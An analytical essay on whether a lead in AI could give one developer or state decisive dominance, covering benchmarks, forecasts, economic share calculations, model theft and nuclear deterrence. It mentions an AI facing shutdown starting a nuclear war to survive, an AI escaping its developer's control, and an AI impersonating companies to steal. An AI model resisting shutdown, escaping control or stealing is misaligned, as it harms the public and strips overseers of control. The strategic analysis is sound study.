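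The models also do less well on real work than on tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents in October 2026 completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tests, systems succeeded about half the time on tasks several times as long. METR had warned of such a difference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and it measures their length by timing people who lack the background knowledge of regular staff and so take longer.

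Naam draws a stronger conclusion. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than those extrapolations between June and October.

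OpenAI's own data complicate the second claim. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Because they did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Progress looks slower at Naam's 80% threshold because agents still fail at some kinds of work, whatever the length of the task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve OpenAI's models to users.

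Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

### Forecasts and outcomes

AI forecasting has a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. I. J. Good expected an intelligent machine in about 1993. Shah and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Many forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast.

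Forecasts made with more careful methods have also shifted by more than a decade. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared AI training with the computation done in a human brain, gave a median date of 2052 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 she moved it to 2040. These revisions suggest that recent progress had surprised the forecasters.

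Forecasters have also tended to underestimate short-term progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, whose median prediction was that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. With nearly eight months left and horizons doubling about every four months, the forecast was on track to be far too low. The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

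By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than occurred, according to a later grading of its predictions. Naam notes that it predicted AI would complete software tasks several months long by late 2026, when METR's new tests put the length at about a week. For real research tasks, he estimates that the predicted length was more than 100 times too high. AI may soon reach the predicted level if progress remains exponential, since a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months.

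The scenario may have been too cautious on another measure. METR found that the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz reads as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Both judgements can be right, because a company may get a great deal of help from systems that cannot finish long projects alone. But anyone using the scenario to estimate how soon AI would transform research would have reached different conclusions depending on which forecast they checked.

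Forecasts for tests and for general intelligence have also moved in opposite directions. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated chance that AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in October 2024, according to Shah and colleagues. More recently, the site's median date for the first general AI system moved later, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. One plausible reason is that forecasters have seen AI pass test after test without doing everything they thought passing would require. If so, forecasters have learned more about the tests but are not much more certain about when AI will transform the economy.

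### Surprise on a test and surprise in power

Even large breaks in a trend have been hard to recognise as they happened. As nostalgebraist recalls, people became alarmed about the acceleration of 2024 only once it had clearly happened. It takes several data points to tell that the rate of progress has changed, and at the current speed a few months of waiting can span a whole generation of models.

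In mathematics, the surprise came from single results. In *AI #196*, from November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mowshowitz also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was astonished by the wider run of AI proofs. Such a result does not give its owner control of anything, and everyone can read a published proof.

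Better hacking scores have a more obvious use, but by the autumn they had not visibly changed the wider world either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch data in which the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Possible reasons are that companies restrict what their released models will do, that defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and that the most skilled attackers go undetected. The data cannot distinguish between these, and a government with a powerful model might be saving it for a crisis. They do show that a jump in test scores need not bring a jump in damage within a few months.

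A developer whose model gets a surprising score also rarely stays far ahead of the others for long. Astra doubled the July record on ARC-AGI-3, but its lead over Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index was two points, or about seven weeks of progress. To gain a decisive advantage, a developer would have to turn the ability behind the score into something rivals could neither copy nor defend against in time.

The closest case came in December 2026. Mowshowitz reported that three US bodies, including the National Security Agency, had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. The details were still unclear when he wrote, but he used the episode to warn that AI would gain abilities nobody had considered in advance. He added that some of these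 discoveries could be terrifying, especially if closed models held by American firms did not have a large lead. Nobody could have foreseen this case from the index or the time horizons, because neither shows which problem AI will solve next. Encryption protects banks, armies and governments, and replacing it takes time even after a public warning.

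## How large a lead has to be, and how resources can change in value

To judge when a lead would amount to dominance, one has to express it as a share of the world's resources, because a lead of two points on an index, or of four months, does not by itself give anyone power over other people.

### From productivity to a share of the world

Suppose that a project produces a share s of the world's output and then becomes m times as productive, while everyone else carries on as before. Its output rises to sm and the rest of the world still produces 1 − s, so its new share is

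sm / (1 − s + sm)

A project that starts with 0.01% gets 9% of the world's output if m is 1,000, 50% if m is 10,000, and 90% if m is about 90,000.

Christiano's team with a billion-dollar budget would start from much less. World output was roughly $80 trillion in 2014, so $1 billion was little more than 0.001% of it. A thousandfold gain would bring the team's output to $1 trillion, less than the $1.8 trillion or so that governments were spending each year on their armed forces. A 10,000-fold gain would bring it to $10 trillion, or 11% of world output with the team's gain included. That share explains why Christiano, who had first written that the team would need something like a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the world, then told Caleiro that such a gain would leave it with only "a modest fraction of total output". The team would need a gain of about 80,000-fold to produce half of world output.

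The formula overstates the project's gains because it values the extra output at the old prices. A company that wrote 10,000 times as much software could not sell it all at today's prices, and it would still depend on other people's chips, electricity and raw materials.

Caleiro's first objection was that a project need only overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies. On the same figures, matching the world's military budgets takes an 1,800-fold gain instead of an 80,000-fold one, although a year's spending is worth much less than the weapons armies have built up over decades. Other participants in Grace's discussion pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Critics of the comparison replied that epidemics had weakened both empires and that many local people had joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thought the local allies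 made the comparison better, because an AI system could also win by advising one side in a war between humans. The formula leaves this out because it counts only what a project itself produces, and not the allies' resources it can use.

His second objection was that a project could steal faster than the world economy grows. At 3% growth, an $80 trillion economy adds $2.4 trillion a year, so the project would have to steal more each year than the world spent on its armies. Caleiro suggested that an AI system could impersonate companies, using their names, signatures and bank accounts, or copy the Italian mafia by combining legitimate business with theft and sabotage of the police. These methods might work for a while, but theft on that scale would be hard to hide. Once the victims noticed, the project would face the confiscation that Christiano expected.

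The third objection is that a singleton might need less control than is usually assumed. Caleiro noted that Bostrom originally wanted a singleton to restrain evolutionary competition, which might otherwise favour beings that do nothing but compete efficiently, at the expense of play, display and perhaps consciousness. A project that could only restrain this competition might need far less than half of the world's resources. Christiano replied that a singleton with such limited powers would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean. His doubt is reasonable, because a project that restrained competition everywhere would need to overrule anyone who resisted, which is close to the ordinary standard of dominance.

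### From months to multiples

Developers' leads are usually stated in months. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. The same four months can therefore mean very different things. The last two columns of this table apply the share formula and assume that twice the capability means twice the productivity:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage after a 4-month lead | New share, starting from 0.01% | New share, starting from 1% |
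|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 0.16% | 14% |
| 10 days | about 4,000 times | 29% | 98% |

The assumption about productivity is the weakest part of this calculation. The time horizons METR measures double about every four months, but a system that can finish tasks twice as long may do much more than twice as much useful work, if the longer tasks are the valuable ones, or hardly more than before, if people still have to check everything.

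To go from 0.01% to 90%, a project needs an advantage of about 16.5 doublings. This is a lead of five and a half years at the first pace in the table, and five and a half months at the fastest.

Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six twentieth-century technologies. The second country followed the first by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 months with the hydrogen bomb, four months with both satellites and intercontinental missiles, one month with human spaceflight, and 60 months with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. If capability doubled every four months, these lags would make the leader between 1.2 and 33,000 times as capable as the follower. Even the longest lag would take a project from 0.01% of the world's output to more than three-quarters, but not to 90%.

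A lead can also become more important during a takeoff while staying the same length. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, when the system does most of its own improving, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival starts six months later and progresses at the same rate. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches crossover.

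### How far apart developers are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. The lag is therefore roughly how long the rest of the world waits for capabilities that the leading companies already sell.

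Epoch also gives the average difference in scores, eight points, and compares it with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the recent trend on Epoch's index of 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. So closed models may have had today's open-model scores four months ago, but open models would probably take longer than four months to reach the current frontier.

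The lag also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of assembling furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting might make those models look worse than they are. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep chasing closed ones permanently, but objects that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities have spread.

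The leading companies are closer to one another. In Epoch's figures for the spring of 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. OpenAI's lead over Google was equivalent to a little over two months of progress, and the margins of error were several times larger than the gap between their scores. These scores leave out any better systems the companies were keeping for their own researchers.

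### How a lead shrinks, and how a developer keeps one

Followers have an easier job than leaders, because they already know which approach works. They can read published research, hire the leader's staff and train their own models on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers, a technique called distillation. They can also steal the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a few months of quick fixes could bring a company to level four or five.

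Kokotajlo says security experts at the leading companies told him they assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it really wanted, according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with him. They also told him that stronger security would slow them down against their competitors. This is second-hand testimony about what unnamed people assume, so it is weak evidence of actual thefts. But the incentive is plausible, because a company that fears its nearest commercial rival most may give up protection against a state in order to move faster.

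One participant in Grace's discussion asked why a rival who obtained the leader's code would not simply run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to admit that its own approach was losing, and that the code might work only on the leader's computers. A theft also gives the rival only what the leader had that day. If capability doubled monthly and a rival stole a new model every four months, it could fall up to 16 times behind before the next theft, unless it could improve what it stole. It would also need enough chips to run the model on a similar scale.

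Bostrom gives other reasons why a large lead might be easier to keep than a small one. The leader may move to methods that do not work on its rivals' older systems. Once AI does most of the research, the project also has fewer employees who might leave for a competitor or sell secrets. He does not consider that a thief could steal the whole AI workforce by copying one model.

Secrecy can preserve a lead for years in a field that depends more on ideas than on factories. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew how to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics rediscovered the methods in 1976 and 1978. This lead did not make Britain dominant, partly because an idea has few uses while it stays inside one agency.

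A company that keeps a new technology secret also gives up the income from selling it. Grace thinks the choice between selling and hoarding will probably be obvious when the time comes, even though it is hard to predict now. She suggests that the inventor of writing might have seen it as a way to take power by thinking faster, but probably should not have kept it to themselves. Writing is of little use to someone if nobody else can read it. A system that can do research on its own is a better candidate for hoarding, because its owner can benefit from it without sharing it.

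### Dominance without a jump

In his essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo argues that during the industrial age, a country thirty years ahead of the rest in technology could have conquered them. If AI made innovation 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times, 0.3 years would be. That is less than four months, about the lag that Epoch finds between closed and open models. On this argument, faster innovation could make a lead of ordinary length decisive without any break in the trend.

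Readers of the essay pointed out that its argument shifts from countries to companies. A nation thirty years ahead has modern factories, armies and food supplies, while a company with the same lead has better products. The right comparison would be with a single firm sent thirty years into the past, which might grow rich but would not obviously conquer anyone. Another reader recalled that navies of the battleship era gained little from a superior design, because every country with good shipyards adopted it and the competition resumed. If AI is similar, having the most chips and factories matters more than having the idea first.

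The essay also describes how a leader could lengthen its lead. Other developers trade with one another, publish and leak, and the leader can use everything they reveal while hiding its own discoveries. A large group of rivals cannot easily keep its discoveries secret, because some members will reveal them. Kokotajlo cited DeepMind, which as of 2019 was losing large sums each year while its parent company paid for its research.

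Christiano replied that companies normally license their discoveries because the income pays for more research, so a project that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors and would fall behind. The computer engineer Wei Dai added that if AI were already making the economy grow that fast, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into AI research, and even Google could not match that spending for long without selling something. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, writing that the investors who could afford a secretive project one year would be much poorer than those funding research the next.

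The same exchange produced two ways around the problem. Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do this with their closed models, although others can still learn something from the models' answers through distillation. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, so the project's budget would grow as the rest of the economy did. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He still doubted that a private company could, and this remained the main point of disagreement.

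Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who favour racing seem to imagine one level of AI that confers dominance over everyone at the level below. Dominance may instead require a large gap, such as having level 30 when rivals have level 15. If each level were one doubling, 15 levels would be a 33,000-fold advantage and would take five years to build up at the pace of 2026. They consider it an open question whether anyone could build up such a lead. They start from the sceptical case made by Brundage and Werner, who argue that returns to computing power and data diminish, so that each step forward is harder for the leader than for those following. But they note that gains in algorithmic efficiency might not be subject to this limit. Theft, or sabotage by states that saw themselves losing, could also keep the gap small.

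They consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could open such a gap quickly. They reply that rapid, careless development would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a developer that has lost control of its systems has no decisive advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weaker reason to think dominance is unlikely, because the escaped AI might have the advantage itself.

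Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the gap to open through economic growth as well as research. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that robots could raise growth to tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would far outgrow those of the countries behind. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. That might be enough for dominance, even without a sudden jump in AI capability. But the slower country could see the gap growing in published statistics, and would have ten years to copy the technology or form alliances. Aschenbrenner thinks the military gap would open sooner, within a few years.

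Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a sound answer to the claim that dominance requires a jump. It holds only if progress is very fast or a state backs the project, and if the leader keeps its methods from spreading for the whole period.

Complete world domination may also be too high a threshold for deciding what is dangerous. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala proposed the term *major strategic advantage* for a level of technology and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An actor with that much power could kill millions of people without being able to govern the survivors. Sotala has pointed out that an AI system about to be shut down might start a nuclear war it expected to lose, if the confusion improved its chances of surviving. A major advantage could come from a lead in a single skill, such as hacking or designing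 viruses, and the share formula can't be used to calculate how large that lead would have to be. Several actors could also have a major advantage at the same time, whereas only one can have a decisive advantage.

### When a resource changes in value

Christiano considered a revaluation of resources the most realistic path to dominance. If what an actor owns becomes more valuable relative to everything else, its share of the world's resources can grow without it becoming more productive than its competitors. In his example, a company goes from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% because AI research capacity rises in value. The share formula applies here too if m is the factor by which the company's assets rise in price relative to everything else. To reach 90%, m would have to be about 90,000.

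The example also requires the company to own nearly all of the resource. If AI research capacity makes up 0.1% of the world's wealth and the company owns a tenth of it, the company has its 0.01%. But if research capacity then rises to 90% of all wealth, the company has only 9%. A revaluation enriches every owner of the resource in the same proportion, so it doesn't put any of them ahead of the others. The company gets 90% only if the resource was originally worth 0.01% of the world's wealth and the company owned all of it. Christiano allowed for this by adding that the resource might be some more specific kind of research. If the resource had four equal owners, each would end up with 22.5% of the world's wealth, which is enormous, but the other three would be just as rich.

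Surprise matters because people act on what they expect. If investors believed there was a 10% chance that research capacity would be worth a thousand times as much in five years, and wanted a return of 10% a year, they would already pay about 60 times its present price. The price rise itself only makes the original owner rich sooner, but the anticipation behind it reduces the owner's eventual share. High prices attract competitors, who build their own research capacity and make the existing stock less scarce. To keep up with them, the owner sells shares to raise money, so outsiders get part of any later gain. Chipmakers, electricity companies and researchers can charge more once they know what the owner expects to earn. Governments have time to tax or regulate the owner's business, or to demand a stake in it.

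If nobody outside the company expects the change, none of this happens, and the company can hire researchers at ordinary wages, buy chips at ordinary prices and keep all its shares until they are worth most of the world's wealth. Christiano made the same point in his later exchange with Kokotajlo. He said that a small project could have more computing power than everyone else combined only if the market had badly mispriced it, and he thought people should then ask why the market was failing.

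Anticipation works less well when the scarce resource is a secret method. Investors may expect AI research to become extremely valuable without knowing which company has the method, and competitors cannot copy a method they do not know exists. Shares in a private company may also be hard to buy. Nobody can profit from predicting that AI will kill everyone or make property rights worthless, so prices may reflect those outcomes poorly even if many investors fear them.

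### What investors appear to expect

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed interest rates as a test of what markets expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Both groups would rather spend or borrow, and this pushes up interest rates after inflation. In a standard model,

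r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies one of 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add another ten points.

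Long-term real rates were far below such levels at the start of 2023. Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, within about thirty years. Their evidence predates GPT-4, and interest rates also respond to central banks, government debt and ageing populations. An investor who disagreed with the market might also have to wait many years for a bet to pay off. But if the conclusion is right, it supports Christiano's worry, because a revaluation could still be likely and would surprise most of the people whose money is at stake.

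Computing power, by contrast, has been rising in importance publicly and at a pace that forecasters predicted, as we would expect if people anticipated its change in value. In June 2026 Stewart reported that the capital spending of the largest cloud-computing companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. That is roughly 55% a year, which is fast but far short of the tenfold rise in one year that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view. Demand for the output of AI models also appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computers to produce it. Large companies that can afford to build data centres have been building them, which has kept any one AI developer from owning most of the computing power.

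An AI company's price can show roughly how likely investors think an extreme outcome is. If investors value a company at $1.4 trillion and private wealth worldwide is about $500 trillion, the company is worth nearly 0.3% of that wealth. For it to hold 90% of the world's wealth, its assets would need to rise about 3,200-fold in relative value, instead of the 90,000-fold in Christiano's example. Competitors would already have seen part of the company's rise, and outside investors would probably own much of the company.

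At a price of $1.4 trillion, those investors must also think the company is very unlikely to get half of the world's wealth, or doubt that shareholders would be allowed to keep it. Half of the world's wealth would be $250 trillion, so even a 1% chance of getting it would be worth $2.5 trillion before any discount for time and risk, well above the price of the whole company. The price reflects an expectation of very large profits, but almost all of a revaluation on Christiano's scale would still come as a surprise.

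## Whether a lead in AI would defeat armed rivals

An actor that owned most of the world's wealth might still be unable to dominate an armed state. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in making its government give up anything it really cares about. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He and co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that nuclear weapons limit what any economic or military lead can achieve. How much power a lead in AI would bring therefore depends largely on whether AI can remove that limit.

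### What a decisive military advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what would have to be true for the first state with superintelligent AI to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military capability would have to improve extremely rapidly or abruptly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. The AI would also have to prevent nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman assume these conditions without arguing for them. They aim to show that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous even if its supporters were right that the winner would gain this advantage.

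They think a leader is less likely to pull away gradually, because the losing states would see the result coming and could spy on the project or attack it. Gradual gains also tend to spread across borders, and a country can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier. This last point applies better to technologies that everyone can buy, such as electricity, than to an AI system that its owner keeps secret.

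How sudden the jump must be depends on how quickly rivals adapt. Winter-Levy compares that speed with the speed at which AI progress turns into military advantage. If threatened states adapt more slowly, the leader has a window in which it could attack, even if AI capabilities have improved smoothly. Slow bureaucracies could create such a window as easily as a technical jump could.

### Finding and stopping nuclear weapons

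Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still reply with a devastating one. An attacker could try to prevent that reply by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, shooting down the missiles that survive, or cutting the communications that carry the order to fire.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But the drones have limited endurance, an attacker would need enormous numbers of them, and some would have to operate in waters the rival defends. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The United States became good at tracking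 Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. But according to Winter-Levy, its tracking was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding these because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A country does not need equally good AI to hide its launchers, because it can use crude methods such as decoy trucks, nets over roads and faster driving. But it may not know how well these methods are working. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a warning from RAND, an American research organisation, that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might make a state feel much less secure.

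Missile defence has to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. It also has to tell warheads from decoys, which are cheaper to build than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But even a perfect defence against missiles would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled into the country beforehand.

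Command networks may be more vulnerable, and Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike. It is also the hardest to assess, because states keep both their networks and their hacking tools secret. An attacker can't safely test its software on the real target, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy some bunkers, which lie 700 metres underground. And cutting off a government does not disarm its forces. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A successful hack might gain the attacker some time, but the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons.

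In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. According to the editors' summary, he argues that AI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because the task is too complex, nobody can rehearse it, and defenders have many ways to adapt. He concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

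### Why 95% might not be enough

Rodriguez, who conducted the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises them as holding that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose that a rival has 300 warheads and that each one's fate is independent of the others:

| Destroyed in the first strike | Survivors stopped by missile defence | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
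|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | none | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.75 | 47% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.15 | 86% |

Without a first strike, a missile defence that stopped 95% of the warheads would give the same result as the first row. Even with a 99% effective strike and a 95% effective defence, the attacker would have about a one-in-seven chance of losing at least one city.

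In reality, warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one submarine can carry as many as 200. This makes complete success more likely than in the table, but failure much worse. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, there would be a 40% chance that at least one escaped.

Strategists disagree about how much a country gains by reducing a rival's nuclear retaliation without preventing it. Many academics think it gains little if the retaliation would still be devastating. The US government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A country that expected to lose only two could make more credible threats, and might win concessions with them. Complete domination would be harder to achieve with such threats, because it threatens the survival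 of the rival's government, which then has every reason to fire its remaining weapons. The leader in AI would also have to disarm or coerce every other nuclear-armed state, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

### Aschenbrenner's lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and expects that a lead of one to three years in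 superintelligence could be equally decisive.

He thinks this advantage would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. Better sensors could locate submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's country and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI progress were fast enough, he adds, a lead of months could be decisive, because the leader might have substantially superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. The leader might then win before deploying its AI widely, by hacking the rival's forces, threatening its leaders with small drone swarms or developing new biological weapons.

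The Gulf War supports his claim about conventional armies, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped without occupying the country. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. The remaining 1% would be about three missiles, which did limited damage with conventional warheads but could each have destroyed a city with a nuclear one.

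Much of what Aschenbrenner describes also requires large numbers of physical machines. With a lead of a few months, an actor would have to design the drones and interceptors, build the factories, and produce and deploy the weapons before rivals caught up. Hacking is more feasible in that time because it needs no factories. Biological weapons and threats to individual leaders could cause terrible harm, but neither would stop a submarine from firing. His argument is therefore stronger for a lead of years than for a lead of months.

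Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a lead in AI could undermine deterrence more slowly, without superintelligence or better robots. He argues that deterrence has survived because disarming a rival costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, and the country behind in AI could no longer protect itself simply by building more missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford dense networks of radar satellites to search for submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

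At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending and administration about another 21%. If AI reduced both to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds and four-fifths of production spending. Pimpale expects it to eliminate some, because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

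These projects would also be visible. Rivals could watch the satellites go up and would have years to respond, whereas the months in Aschenbrenner's scenario might leave them almost no time. Winter-Levy points to one dangerous exception. A country could suddenly become much better at interpreting data it already collects, with no new satellite or factory to notice. Its rivals' submarines and launchers would then be easier to find than their owners believed.

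### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That lead is one of the longest on Bostrom's list, and the weapon was a far larger jump than any other in the AI Impacts study. But the American stockpile was small. According to figures the government later declassified, the country had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

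The country could have used even fewer bombs at short notice than these numbers suggest. In April 1947, the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of the bombs was assembled and ready. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

American military planners knew they had too few atomic bombs. In September 1945 they listed 66 Soviet cities and estimated that destroying them would take at least 123 bombs, a number the United States did not have until the last year of its nuclear monopoly. A war plan from the end of 1948 called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. In May 1949, a committee of officers led by the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or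 stop its army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and replacing the bombs quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's findings support the second participant, at least for the 1949 stockpile. In 1945 the United States had only two bombs.

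The United States had reasons for restraint besides weakness. Winter-Levy says American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they wanted neither another war nor the reputation of an aggressor. The country had also brought most of its soldiers home, leaving too few to occupy a territory as large as the Soviet Union. The nuclear monopoly also gave it little power to coerce. In 1948 communists took control of Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

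By Bostrom's definition, the US nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive advantage. It might have become one if it had lasted longer, because the stockpile nearly quadrupled in 1948 and more than tripled in 1949. The Soviet Union caught up before the United States had turned its scientific lead into an arsenal large enough to win a war. An AI developer could turn some kinds of lead into power much faster, because copying a hacking program takes seconds, while making plutonium took huge factories and years of work. For drones, satellites and interceptors, the delay between design and a usable force would still matter.

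### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests are the usual evidence that a small group with better technology can defeat an empire. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who suggested that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower the rest as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. The details of the conquests make victory for that country look less certain than the comparison implies.

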